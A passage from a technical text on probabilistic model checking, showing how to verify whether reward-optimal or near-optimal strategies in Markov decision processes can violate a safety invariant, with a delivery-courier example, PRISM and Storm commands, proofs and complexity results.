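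Other requirements, such as "return to the charger again and again", have no definite moment of violation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a general method for these, which builds a more complicated automaton and looks for sets of states in which the agent can remain forever. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. The method works unchanged on the restricted MDP, where it gives the probabilities over all optimal strategies.

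### The worst case as a lexicographic problem

Finding the largest probability of a violation among optimal strategies is a *lexicographic* problem, meaning that the second objective only decides between strategies that tie on the first. The first objective is to maximise the discounted reward, and the second is to maximise the probability of entering a forbidden state. Going straight to the laboratory gives the courier (9, 1), taking the corridor gives (9, 0), and waiting once before going to the laboratory gives (8.1, 1). The laboratory ranks first, the corridor second and the delayed trip third. Minimising the second objective instead gives the smallest probability of a violation among optimal strategies.

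Designers usually put safety first. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot patrols four rooms, and a dangling wire blocks the short way between two of them. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. If it earns a reward for each completed round, fixing the wire has the higher discounted value despite the risk, because the route is shorter. If the safety rule forbids damage to the robot, no reward-optimal strategy is safe. Hahn and colleagues instead rank the probability of patrolling forever above the reward, and their robot learns to take the detour. The safety check puts reward first because its purpose is to find out what an agent that maximizes only reward might do.

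Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm for lexicographic problems in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*. The algorithm solves the most important objective, deletes every action that is not optimal for it, and repeats this for each later objective using only the remaining actions. They prove that the deletions do not change the best attainable result.

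Their setting is broader than an MDP because it includes an opponent, but their objectives are only to reach or avoid certain states. If a run ends at those states, the algorithm solves one ordinary problem per objective. Otherwise a strategy may have to remember which of those states it has visited, and n objectives can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 subproblems. Objectives to reach a goal eventually also need an extra condition, because a player could otherwise put off reaching the goal forever. Discounted rewards don't need this condition, since every strategy that takes only optimal actions is optimal.

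Chatterjee and colleagues tested the algorithm in PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for models with several players. They compared its running time with the total time for solving each objective separately. These are the largest versions of their four case studies:

| Case study | Objectives, most important first | States | Actions per state, original | Actions per state after the first deletion | Time, lexicographic | Time, separate objectives |
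|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game | win; draw | 96,295 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 3 s | 2 s |
| Self-driving car | avoid an accident; reach the destination | 502 | 1.56 | 1.07 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Rescue robot | save a person; avoid damage to the robot | 400,000 | 2.52 | 1.01 | 548 s | 435 s |
| Intruder | avoid an observer; leave the area; find an item | 1,436,404 | 2.13 | 1.51 | 281 s | 172 s |

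The lexicographic calculation took about 1.3 times as long as the separate calculations for the rescue robot and 1.6 times as long for the intruder. The number of ties varied much more. Almost every action in the dice game was optimal for winning, while the rescue robot had hardly any choice left after the first objective. The rescue robot example is the most similar to the safety check because it puts the task before safety, but it breaks the remaining ties in favour of safety.

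The timings are more informative than the action counts. The implementation stopped value iteration once no value changed by more than 10⁻⁸, so, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, it could not compute exact values. It may therefore have deleted some actions that were tied with those it kept. The case studies also contain no discounted rewards, so we cannot tell from them how many ties such rewards typically leave.

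Storm has offered lexicographic model checking since version 1.7.0 (July 2022). A user lists the objectives in a `multi(...)` query and adds the option `--lex`. Version 1.11.0 (2025) added discounted properties for MDPs, but its release announcement does not mention using them in lexicographic queries.

A user could instead make each step end the run with probability 1 − γ, which turns the discounted reward into a probability of success, and list that probability first. This keeps the verdict but changes the size of the risk. With γ = 0.9, the courier's first step ends the run with probability 0.1, so the largest probability of entering the laboratory falls from 1 to 0.9. Deleting the actions separately avoids this change and lets the engineer decide how to treat near-ties.

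### Running the check in PRISM or Storm

Version 4.11 of PRISM, released on 9 October 2026, added several features that make the check easier, including discounted rewards and a format that stores a whole model in one text file. PRISM still has no command that keeps all optimal actions and deletes the rest, so a short script has to do that. For the courier, the sequence is:

1. Write the model in a file `courier.prism`, with the label "forbidden" for the laboratory and "safe" for all other states.
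2. Compute V* with `Rmax=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]`, using a filter to print the value of every state.
3. Export the MDP with `prism courier.prism -exportmodel courier.pexp:precision=17`.
4. Run a script that computes the value of each action, deletes the non-optimal ones and writes the rest to `pruned.pexp`.
5. Search the restricted MDP with `prism -importmodel pruned.pexp -ex -pf 'A [ G "safe" ]'`.
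6. Replace the query in step 5 with `Pmin=? [ F "forbidden" ]` and then `Pmax=? [ F "forbidden" ]`.

The query in step 5 checks whether all paths stay in safe states. If they don't, PRISM produces a path that reaches an unsafe state, as PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* explains. For the courier, this path leads from the start to the laboratory, and step 6 gives 0 and 1.

To confirm the counterexample, the engineer can add `-exportstrat worst.pexp` to the `Pmax` query. PRISM then saves the Markov chain produced by a worst-case strategy. In this chain, `P=? [ F "forbidden" ]` should give 1 and `R=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]` should give 9. A reward below 9 would mean either that the script kept a non-optimal action or that the exported strategy does not specify how the courier continues after entering the laboratory.

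Negative rewards can spoil the result, because PRISM's *Reward-based properties* rules them out for discounted sums. To avoid them, an engineer can add the same constant c to the reward of every step, including steps in final states. This raises the value of every strategy by c/(1 − γ), so the optimal actions stay the same.

Rounding in the exported file is another risk. The `precision` option, described in PRISM's *Exporting The Model*, sets the number of significant digits. Seventeen digits are enough to recover any double-precision number, but a script that needs to confirm exact ties should read the fractions from the original model instead.

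Finally, the imported model must have the right initial state. A combined `.pexp` file can hold everything, but PRISM can also split a model into several files. According to PRISM's *Explicit Model Import*, the initial state is then recorded in the labels file rather than the transitions file. If neither the labels file nor the state descriptions are imported, PRISM starts from state 0. If state 0 were "delivered", the courier could never enter the laboratory, and the check would pass whether or not the courier could enter it from the correct initial state.

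A single Python program can do all of this through stormpy, Storm's Python interface. The program can loop over the states, actions and transitions of an MDP to compute the value of each action. It can then build the restricted MDP from a transition matrix, labels and rewards, as stormpy's *Building MDPs* demonstrates, and check it without exporting any files. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a hands-on introduction to Storm, with a focus on MDPs.

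An engineer can also check one tool's results against the other's. Storm 1.13.0 (2026) added support for UMB, a binary model format that PRISM also reads and writes, so the engineer can prune the MDP once and run the safety queries in both tools. If the results differ, there is an error in one tool's search or probabilities. If the pruning script has deleted an optimal action, however, both tools will analyse the same incomplete model and may return the same wrong verdict.

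## Rewards without discounting

Many objectives have no discount factor. Model checkers mostly compute the probability of reaching a goal or the expected total reward, and the operator of a machine that runs indefinitely may care about the average reward per step. The safety check, however, deletes actions based on the theorem that, with discounted rewards, a strategy is optimal exactly when it takes only optimal actions. Without discounting, only one direction of this theorem holds. An optimal strategy still never gives up value in any step, but a strategy that never gives up value may not be optimal, because it may never earn any reward.

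### Waiting costs nothing

Let the value of a strategy be the expectation of r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …. Suppose the MDP is finite, no reward is negative, and V* is finite in every state. The probability of reaching a goal is a special case, with a reward of 1 for the first arrival at the goal and 0 for everything else.

For the original courier, V* is now 10 at the start, in the corridor and in the laboratory. Waiting takes the courier back to the start, where it can still earn 10, so waiting also has Q* = 10 and its loss is 0. The courier can wait a thousand times and then deliver for the full reward, but if it waits forever it earns nothing, even though none of its actions has a loss. Calling waiting an "optimal action" would therefore be misleading, so an action with zero loss is usually called *conserving*.

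The Bellman equation also stops having a unique solution. At the start state it becomes V(start) = max(V(start), 10), where the first term comes from waiting. Every number from 10 upwards solves this equation. The true V* is the smallest non-negative solution. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves this for the problem of reaching a target before a forbidden set.

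A program that converges to a larger solution deletes the wrong actions. If value iteration begins with an estimate of 20 for the start, the estimate stays at 20. Waiting then looks conserving, while both routes appear to lose 10. The program deletes the routes, so the search for forbidden states never leaves the start and the check passes, even though an optimal courier may go through the laboratory. Starting the estimates at 0 avoids this error because they then approach the smallest solution from below.

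### Conserving and equalizing strategies

Adding up the losses along a run shows what else an optimal strategy needs. With γ = 1, the identity for the first n steps is

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] = V*(s₀) − E[V*(sₙ)] − E[loss₀ + loss₁ + … + lossₙ₋₁]

With discounting, the term E[V*(sₙ)] had a factor γⁿ, which shrank it to zero. Now it may stay large. As n grows, the left side rises to the value of the strategy, because no reward is negative. The expected losses also rise, but never above V*(s₀), so the remaining term must have a limit too:

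value of the strategy = V*(s₀) − E[loss₀ + loss₁ + …] − limit of E[V*(sₙ)]

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so a strategy is optimal if and only if both are zero. The first is zero if the strategy is thrifty, meaning that it takes only conserving actions, and the second is zero if the strategy is equalizing. The courier that waits forever has no losses, but its limit is 10, so its value is 0.

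Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage published this characterisation in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) moved the result into standard probability theory and added conditions for near-optimal strategies, which Dubins and Savage had not considered. Groenewegen's *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games* (1981) extended it to games with several players.

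Call a state *exhausted* if its V* is 0, so that the agent can earn nothing more. From an exhausted state the agent can only move to other exhausted states, because a successor with positive value would give the state itself positive value. In a finite MDP, V* has a positive minimum over all other states, so E[V*(sₙ)] tends to zero exactly when the probability that the agent is still in one of them tends to zero. A strategy is therefore equalizing if and only if it reaches an exhausted state with probability 1. For the courier, this *progress condition* means that it must eventually deliver the parcel.

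Some problems meet the condition automatically. The 2009 theorem on reaching a target assumes that every strategy eventually enters either the target or the forbidden set, which rules out cycling forever. Every strategy is also equalizing in the games that *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) studies, so thriftiness alone is enough for optimality.

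Costs can have the same effect. Suppose the agent minimises its expected total cost, every step before the goal costs at least c > 0, and the lowest attainable expected cost from each state is finite. A strategy that takes only conserving actions has an expected total cost no higher than the lowest attainable from the start. Its expected number of steps is therefore at most that lowest cost divided by c, so it reaches the goal with probability 1. In all these cases, deleting the non-conserving actions leaves exactly the optimal strategies, as it does with discounting.

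### What deletion keeps, for reaching and for avoiding

In the Frozen Lake experiment by Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, robots following Storm's optimal strategies circled for thousands of steps. The researchers also prove two lemmas, with different implications, about deleting every non-conserving action from an MDP.

For the goal of reaching a target, they prove that every optimal strategy remains after the deletion. Some non-optimal strategies may also remain, such as one that stays in a self-loop, so the smaller MDP over-approximates the set of optimal strategies. They write that it is unclear how to represent that set exactly in finite form.

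For the goal of avoiding a forbidden set, the surviving strategies, which take only conserving actions, are exactly the optimal ones. Let V(s) be the largest probability of staying safe forever from s, and let the run end when the agent enters a forbidden state. A strategy that takes only conserving actions keeps the expectation of V constant, so E[V(sₙ)] = V(s₀) for every n. Since V is 0 in forbidden states and at most 1 elsewhere, the probability of staying safe for n steps is at least E[V(sₙ)], and so at least V(s₀). This holds for every n, so the probability of staying safe forever is also at least V(s₀). Delay does no harm because an agent that circles forever without entering a forbidden state meets the objective.

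This matters for *shielding*, a technique that confines a learner in advance to the actions that keep it as safe as possible. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues point out that such methods can compute the whole optimal set for the first objective because that objective is safety. The safety check puts reward first and safety second, so its first objective can be one for which deletion is inexact.

Deletion is exact for reaching a target only if one adds the progress condition. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues add it by rescaling the MDP. They drop all states with value 0 and multiply the probability of moving from s to s′ by V(s′)/V(s). The new probabilities for a conserving action again add up to 1. A strategy that survives the deletion is optimal if and only if it reaches the target with probability 1 in the rescaled MDP.

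Suppose, for example, that an agent has two actions. "Try" leads to the target or to a dead end, with probability 1/2 each, and "wait" leaves the state unchanged. The agent's value is 1/2. After rescaling, trying reaches the target with probability (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2) = 1, and waiting still leaves the state unchanged. The optimal strategies are therefore those that, with probability 1, eventually try.

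Deleting every action that leads back to an earlier state can remove optimal strategies. On one of the Frozen Lake grids, the best strategy for a robot beside a hole is to step away and come back repeatedly until it happens to slide past the hole, because each round has some chance of success.

A maximally permissive optimal scheduler always exists with discounting, but need not exist without it. For example, suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with a delivery hatch worth 10 and a door to the other room. All four actions are conserving. A multi-strategy can safely allow both hatches and either one of the doors, but if it allows both doors, a compliant courier can walk back and forth forever. Neither of the two one-door multi-strategies can safely allow more actions, and neither contains the other. Both also exclude an optimal courier that walks from A to B, returns to A and then delivers.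 No memoryless multi-strategy describes all the optimal behaviour in these two rooms.

### A side trip and a loop

Two examples with small buildings show how this affects the safety check. In both, a delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, and the safety invariant forbids entering the laboratory.

In the first building, the courier has two actions at the start. "Go" delivers the parcel in one step. "Side" leads into the laboratory, from which the courier can only return to the start. Both actions are conserving, because a courier that has visited the laboratory can still earn 10.

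The only two memoryless deterministic strategies are always taking "go", which is optimal and safe, and always taking "side", which earns nothing and so is not optimal. Checking all memoryless deterministic optimal strategies would therefore find no violation. But a courier that takes "side" once and then "go" earns the full 10 and is certain to enter the laboratory. A courier that tosses a fair coin at every visit to the start also delivers with probability 1 and earns 10, but it enters the laboratory with probability 1/2.

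| Kind of strategy | Possible probabilities of entering the laboratory, optimal strategies only |
|---|---|
| memoryless deterministic | 0 |
| memoryless, possibly randomised | any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 |
| any, including strategies with memory | any value from 0 to 1 |

The middle row stops short of 1 because a memoryless courier that always starts with "side" can never do anything else.

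In the second building, "loop" keeps the courier at the start, and "go" takes it through the laboratory to the delivery point. Both actions are again conserving, so both remain in the restricted MDP. No optimal strategy is safe, because a courier that never leaves the start earns nothing, and every courier that earns 10 passes through the laboratory. However, the query `Pmin=? [ F "forbidden" ]` on the restricted MDP gives 0, because a courier that loops forever never enters the laboratory. From this minimum and the largest probability of 1, an engineer could wrongly conclude that safety depends on tie-breaking and that a safe optimal strategy is available.

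### The worst-case check remains exact

The search for forbidden states is exact, provided that "every optimal strategy" includes strategies with memory. In a finite MDP with non-negative rewards and finite values, some optimal strategy can enter a forbidden state if and only if a path of conserving actions leads there from the start. This holds even in the first building, where the path found by the search follows a strategy that never delivers.

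One direction follows from the characterisation above. An optimal strategy takes only conserving actions, so any history in which it enters a forbidden state is a path in the restricted MDP.

For the other direction, suppose the search has found such a path, with k steps. Let the agent take the path's actions until it reaches the end or a random transition takes it off the path, and then switch to a strategy that is optimal from every state. The switch comes after at most k steps, and no action before it has a loss. By the identity, the expected rewards before the switch and the expected V* at the switch add up to V*(s₀). After the switch, the agent earns that V* in expectation, so its expected total reward is V*(s₀), which is optimal. It also follows the whole path with positive probability, so it can enter the forbidden state.

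The proof needs a strategy that is optimal from every state, and a memoryless deterministic one always exists. There are finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, so one of them is optimal from every state for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. As these discount factors approach 1, the discounted values rise to the undiscounted ones, so no other strategy can have a higher total reward.

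The largest probability of a violation is also exact. A model checker can compute it with `Pmax=? [ F "forbidden" ]` on the restricted MDP, along with a memoryless deterministic strategy that attains it. That strategy may earn too little reward to be optimal, but the agent can switch to optimal play once it has entered a forbidden state or reached a state from which the worst-case strategy has no chance of entering one. The agent only has to remember whether it has switched. In a finite MDP, the switch happens after finitely many steps with probability 1, so the delay does not reduce the agent's reward.

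An engineer who inspects the exported worst-case strategy should know about this switch. In the first building, the model checker would export "always side", which has a total reward of 0 instead of 10. The violation is still real, and the right counterexample is the path to the laboratory followed by a separately computed optimal strategy.

For a yes-or-no answer, a strategy with memory can be replaced by the memoryless strategy that picks uniformly at random among the conserving actions in each state. From every state, some path of conserving actions leads to an exhausted state, since otherwise no optimal strategy would exist. The random strategy has a positive probability of following such a path from any state it reaches, so in a finite MDP it reaches an exhausted state with probability 1. It is therefore conserving and equalizing, and hence optimal. It also has a positive probability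 of visiting every state that any optimal strategy can visit. So if the search finds a violation, an agent that breaks ties uniformly at random can commit it.

### The best-case check needs the progress condition

Two of the three possible verdicts remain reliable. The restricted MDP still contains every optimal strategy, so if all its strategies are safe, or none is, the same holds for the optimal ones. The third verdict, that safety depends on tie-breaking, is unreliable because the safe strategy that led to it may circle forever, as in the second building, and so not be optimal.

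A program can find out whether a safe optimal strategy exists in two steps:

1. Delete the forbidden states from the restricted MDP. Then repeatedly delete every action that might lead to a deleted state and every state that has no actions left.
2. If the start is gone, no optimal strategy is safe. Otherwise, compute the largest probability of reaching an exhausted state in what remains. A safe optimal strategy exists if and only if this probability is 1.

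Every state that remains after the first step has an action that keeps the agent among the remaining states. An agent that has reached an exhausted state can therefore stay safe forever, and it remains optimal because all actions are conserving once there is nothing more to earn. In the second building, the first step deletes the laboratory and therefore also "go". The courier can then only loop, so its largest probability of reaching an exhausted state is 0, and the program correctly reports that no optimal strategy is safe. In the first building, the first step deletes "side", and "go" passes the second step.

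If no optimal strategy is completely safe, an engineer may want to know how small the risk can be. Chatterjee and colleagues solve this problem as part of their lexicographic algorithm, for an agent that first maximises the probability of reaching a target and then the probability of avoiding a forbidden set. In their example, an agent in one room has three options:

- It can go to a neighbouring room that leads only back again.
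- It can take an exit that leads with equal probability to a state that is both target and forbidden, or to one that is only forbidden.
- It can take an exit that leads with equal probability to the state that is both target and forbidden, or to a further state. From that further state, chance takes it to a forbidden or a harmless end, again with equal probability.

Either exit reaches the target with probability 1/2. Going next door keeps that probability achievable, so all three options are conserving. A program that maximises safety over these options without further conditions produces a strategy that walks between the two rooms forever, which is perfectly safe but never reaches the target. Chatterjee and colleagues note that an optimal agent may go next door any number of times, as long as it eventually takes an exit.

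They therefore define a *final set*, which consists of the targets and the states from which the agent can no longer reach a target. They prove that a memoryless deterministic strategy is optimal if and only if it takes only locally optimal actions and reaches the final set with probability 1. To find the safest optimal strategy, their algorithm first computes the probability of staying safe from each state in the final set. It then maximises the expected value of that probability when the agent first reaches the set. Circling never reaches the set, so its value is 0. The first exit also has value 0, and the second has value 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The smallest probability of a violation under an optimal strategy is therefore 3/4, whereas a naive calculation on the restricted MDP would give 0.

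The same method works for total rewards, with the exhausted states as the final set. Forbidden states that the agent enters before reaching an exhausted state must count for 0.

### When only memoryless deterministic strategies count

Sometimes an engineer knows that the agent will follow a fixed table with one action per state, but not which table. In the first building, the general check then raises a false alarm, because no such table is both optimal and unsafe. This didn't happen with discounting, but without it, the agent may have to return to a state and take a different action there to be both optimal and unsafe.

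Deciding whether some memoryless deterministic optimal strategy is unsafe is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of deciding, for given vertices x, v and y of a directed graph, whether some path from x to y passes through v and visits no vertex twice. Fortune, Hopcroft and Wyllie (1978) proved that this problem is NP-complete in *The Directed Subgraph Homeomorphism Problem*.

Any instance of it becomes a safety question as follows:

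1. Make each vertex a state and each outgoing arc an action that follows the arc with certainty. Give a vertex without outgoing arcs an action that stays there.
2. Let the agent start at x. Give it a reward of 1 on reaching y, where the run ends, and no other rewards.
3. Make v the only forbidden state.

If y is unreachable from x, the answer to the path problem is no. Otherwise V*(x) is 1, and a strategy is optimal from x if it reaches y with certainty. A memoryless deterministic agent that visits a vertex twice takes the same arc both times and then repeats the same circuit forever, so an agent that reaches y must have followed a path without repetitions. Conversely, a table can prescribe any path without repetitions, because such a path leaves each vertex by at most one arc. Some optimal table therefore enters v exactly when the required path exists, and a fast method for the safety question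 would also solve the path problem. The safety question is also in NP, because a program can quickly check the value and the reachable states of a proposed table.

The path problem is hard because the route to v and the route onwards cannot share any vertex except v. Fortune and colleagues first show that it is NP-complete to find two paths without common vertices, one from W to X and the other from Y to Z. They translate a logical formula into a graph using "switches", small subgraphs in which a path through one side blocks the other side. The two paths exist if and only if some assignment makes the formula true. Merging X with Y then turns the two paths into one path from W to Z through the merged vertex. *Directed Graph Minors and Serial-Parallel Width* (2017) similarly shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a path without repetitions can use a given arc, by adding an arc from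 the end of the first path to the beginning of the second.

The hardness depends on circuits and one-way connections. Fortune and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for graphs without circuits, and in an MDP without circuits the ordinary search answers the question, since no path can repeat a state. *Detours in Directed Graphs* (Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, 2022) lists further easy cases. For a fixed number of paths, the disjoint-paths problem takes polynomial time on undirected graphs and on directed graphs that can be drawn without crossing arcs. A courier whose moves always succeed is therefore easy to check if every corridor can be used in both directions. Such a courier is also easy to check in a single-storey building with one-way doors, if the building's map has no crossings.

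The search through conserving actions is fast and covers every kind of strategy, so if it finds no forbidden state, no optimal table can enter one. The harder question is therefore worth asking only when the search finds a forbidden state.

### Average reward ignores any finite detour

For an agent that works indefinitely, the total reward is often infinite, and the usual objective is the long-run average reward per step. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, call a payoff "shift-invariant" if changing any finite beginning of a run leaves the payoff the same. The average reward has this property, so an agent can do anything for a million steps without lowering its average, as long as it can still get back to where it earns the most reward.

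Suppose a courier makes trips from a depot. Each trip takes two steps and earns 1 if it goes through the corridor, or nothing if it goes through the laboratory. A courier that always uses the corridor averages 1/2 per step. A courier that goes through the laboratory any finite number of times, then always uses the corridor, still averages 1/2 in the long run. It can even keep returning to the laboratory forever, say on trips 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, without lowering this average, because the share of such trips tends to zero.

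In this building, an optimal strategy can be unsafe only if it uses memory, even when randomisation is allowed. A memoryless courier that chooses the laboratory with probability p must use the same probability on every trip, so its average reward falls to (1 − p)/2. With total rewards, a random choice could replace memory because the courier only had to deliver once.

To run the safety check for average reward, one needs to know which actions preserve the best attainable average. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) sets out the two equations that characterise optimal play. Write G(s) for the best average attainable from s, called the *gain*, and r(s, a) for the expected reward of taking a in s:

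G(s) = the largest sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × G(s′), over all available actions a

B(s) = the largest r(s, a) − G(s) + sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × B(s′), over the actions in M(s)

M(s) is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. B, the *bias*, measures how much more than its average the agent earns.

An action outside M(s) permanently lowers the expected gain, so an optimal strategy never takes one. Any action in M(s) can occur in an optimal strategy, because the agent can take it and then play optimally. The exact worst-case check therefore deletes only the actions outside M(s) and searches for a forbidden state.

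If a program also deleted the actions that don't attain the maximum in the second equation, it could delete actions that an optimal strategy may use. In the depot example, the gain is 1/2 everywhere, but a trip through the laboratory earns 1 less than a trip through the corridor, so going to the laboratory doesn't attain that maximum. If the program deleted this action, the check would pass, even though a courier can visit the laboratory and still achieve the best possible average.

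The correct check, however, often deletes nothing. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the gain is the same in all states, and every action attains the maximum in the first equation. Some average-optimal strategy then visits every state, so if any state is forbidden, not every optimal strategy is safe, whatever the rewards are.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Finer criteria narrow the set of optimal strategies. As *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017) observes, streams of rewards that a decision maker might value very differently can have the same average. A *bias-optimal* strategy has the best average and, among all strategies that do, the largest expected total excess over that average. If the running total keeps oscillating, its long-run average is used instead. For finite MDPs, this is the criterion that David Blackwell introduced as 1-optimality.

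In the depot example, one trip through the laboratory reduces the excess by 1, so a bias-optimal courier never makes one. But bias optimality does not rule out the laboratory visit in the building with the side trip. Every courier there has an average of 0, because it earns at most 10 in an endless run. The excess is therefore the total reward, and a courier that visits the laboratory once and then delivers still earns 10.

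A *Blackwell-optimal* strategy is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Under this criterion, delaying a reward lowers its value, if only slightly. In the side-trip building, delivering at once is worth 10, while delivering after one visit to the laboratory is worth 10γ², which is less than 10 for every γ below 1.

| Strategy in the side-trip building | Best average? | Bias-optimal? | Blackwell-optimal? | Enters the laboratory? |
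|---|---|---|---|---|
| "go" at once | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "side" once, then "go" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "side" forever | yes | no | no | yes |

Under Blackwell optimality, every optimal courier in this building is safe. In the other small building, the same criterion rules out looping, so every optimal courier enters the laboratory. In the original building, the corridor and laboratory routes remain tied because they are equally good for every discount factor.

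Under Blackwell optimality, the check can also go back to using one set of actions per state. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a *Blackwell discount factor* below 1, and that for any larger discount factor the discount-optimal strategies are the same as the Blackwell-optimal ones. This holds because the value of a memoryless deterministic strategy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions either agree everywhere or cross at finitely many points, so the ranking of the strategies stays the same beyond the last crossing. An engineer can therefore choose a discount factor above this threshold, compute the optimal actions and run the discounted check unchanged.

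A discount factor below the threshold can give the opposite result. Suppose a route through the laboratory earns 9 on the second step, and a route through the corridor earns 10 on the third. They are worth 9γ and 10γ², so the corridor is better only if γ is above 0.9, and the routes are tied at 0.9. Every optimal courier therefore enters the laboratory at γ = 0.8, but none does at γ = 0.95.

Choosing γ very close to 1 as a precaution makes it harder to distinguish suboptimal actions from optimal ones numerically. In the side-trip building, the loss of "side" is 10(1 − γ²), which is about 0.02 for γ = 0.999 and 0.002 for γ = 0.9999. The margin that a program must allow for its own errors grows as γ approaches 1. If this building is part of a larger model in which the last sweep of value iteration still changed some estimate by 10⁻⁶, the margin is about 0.002 for γ = 0.999 and 0.02 for γ =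 0.9999. The program can therefore delete "side" at γ = 0.999, but at γ = 0.9999 it may have to keep it, and the check may raise a false alarm unless the program continues to iterate or solves for exact values.

The criterion has to match what the agent maximises. Every Blackwell-optimal strategy also has the best average reward, so using a high discount factor is a good way to find one average-optimal strategy, but not all of them. If a learning algorithm scores couriers at the depot only by their long-run average reward, a courier that visits the laboratory on its first trip gets the same score as one that never does. A check with a discount factor close to 1 will not cover the courier that makes the visit.

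## Near-optimal strategies and permissive controllers

The safety check covers only exactly optimal strategies, and learned strategies are seldom exactly optimal. Training stops after a finite time, and many learning algorithms keep a small probability on every action so that the agent continues to explore. Suppose a delivery from the laboratory earns 9.9 instead of 10. Going to the laboratory from the start is then worth 0.9 × 9.9 = 8.91, compared with 9 for the corridor, so its loss is 0.09. The check passes because every optimal courier is safe, but a courier that always goes through the laboratory still earns 99% of the best possible reward.

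### Any tolerance admits some violation

A strategy is *within e of the optimum* if its value from the start is at least V*(start) − e. Here e is a loss an engineer will accept, not the error bound of value iteration. A strategy's shortfall equals its expected discounted total loss, so the strategy is within e of the optimum exactly when that total is at most e.

Suppose that some strategy, however poor, enters a forbidden state with probability p > 0 and has a total expected loss of L > 0. Let the agent toss a biased coin at the start, follow this strategy with probability q and play optimally otherwise. This mixed strategy has expected loss qL, which is at most e if q is at most e/L, and it enters a forbidden state with probability at least qp. So if a forbidden state is reachable, for every e above 0 some randomised strategy within e of optimal enters it with positive probability. If e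 is one millionth, the courier can still go through the laboratory once in 90,000 runs. Checking whether every near-optimal strategy is safe therefore gives the same answer as ordinary verification, which ignores the reward.

This argument depends on randomised strategies. An MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, so a small enough e excludes every non-optimal one. For the courier, any e below 0.09 is small enough. The reward-design condition of Banihashem and colleagues covers only deterministic near-optimal strategies, so it can hold where a condition on randomised strategies would fail.

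### The largest violation probability at a given loss

A more useful question is how likely a violation can be. Let p(e) be the largest probability of entering a forbidden state under any strategy within e of the optimum. A courier that takes the laboratory with probability q loses 0.09q, and waiting first would only add to the loss. Hence p(e) is the smaller of 1 and e/0.09:

| Allowed loss e | Share of the optimal value | Largest probability of entering the laboratory |
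|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.009 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.045 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.09 or more | 1% or more | 1 |

If an engineer already has a strategy, model-checking it is simpler and more precise than using p(e), which is for strategies that do not exist yet. For example, if future training runs reliably come within 0.009 of the optimum, none of the resulting couriers will enter the laboratory with probability above 0.1.

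For a larger MDP, a linear program computes p(e). Suppose the engineer cares about violations in the first N steps. The unknown x(t, s, a) is the probability that at step t the agent is in state s, has not yet entered a forbidden state and takes action a. This is also the expected number of such visits at that step. The program is:

maximise the sum over t, s, a and all forbidden states f of x(t, s, a) × P(s, a, f)

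subject to

- the x(0, start, a) add up to 1;
- for every later step t and every permitted state s′, the x(t, s′, a) add up to the sum over s and a of x(t − 1, s, a) × P(s, a, s′);
- the sum over t, s and a of γᵗ × x(t, s, a) × (loss of a in s) is at most e;
- no x is negative.

The third condition is the reward constraint, which keeps the strategy's value at or above V*(start) − e. The program follows a run only until it first enters a forbidden state, because the agent can play optimally from there without further loss. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses the same method for an agent that should reach two goals. Its linear program covers only the behaviour before the agent reaches one goal, and then counts the best probability of reaching the other. An alternative in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is to let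 the run continue and add one bit to each state to record whether the agent has entered a hazard.

Dividing each x(t, s, a) by the total for that step and state gives a strategy. For the courier with e = 0.045, this strategy takes the corridor and the laboratory with probability 0.5 each.

The risk p(e) is a concave function of the allowed loss e, because an agent can choose at random between a strategy with a small loss and one with a larger loss. Doubling the allowed loss therefore at most doubles the risk, and no later increase of the same size adds more risk than the first.

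Passing the exact check also gives a bound on the risk of near-optimal strategies that needs no linear program. Every violating run must then include a non-optimal action before it enters a forbidden state. If d is the smallest positive loss in the MDP, a run that violates the invariant within N steps loses at least γᴺ⁻¹ × d, so the probability of such a run is at most e/(γᴺ⁻¹ × d). This bound weakens quickly as N grows.

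### Agents that work without a deadline

Over an endless run, p(e) can jump from 0 to 1 as soon as e is above 0. For example, the courier that makes trips from a depot earns 1 at the end of each two-step trip through the corridor and nothing for a trip through the laboratory. With γ = 0.9, a visit to the laboratory loses 0.9 on the first trip but only 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, on the fiftieth. By delaying the visit long enough, the courier can stay within any positive e of the optimal return and still be certain to enter the laboratory.

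The courier does not need memory for this. If it chooses the laboratory with probability 0.001 on every trip, it loses 0.1% of its reward, but it has a 9.5% chance of entering the laboratory within 100 trips and is certain to enter it eventually. A learner that explores behaves in much the same way.

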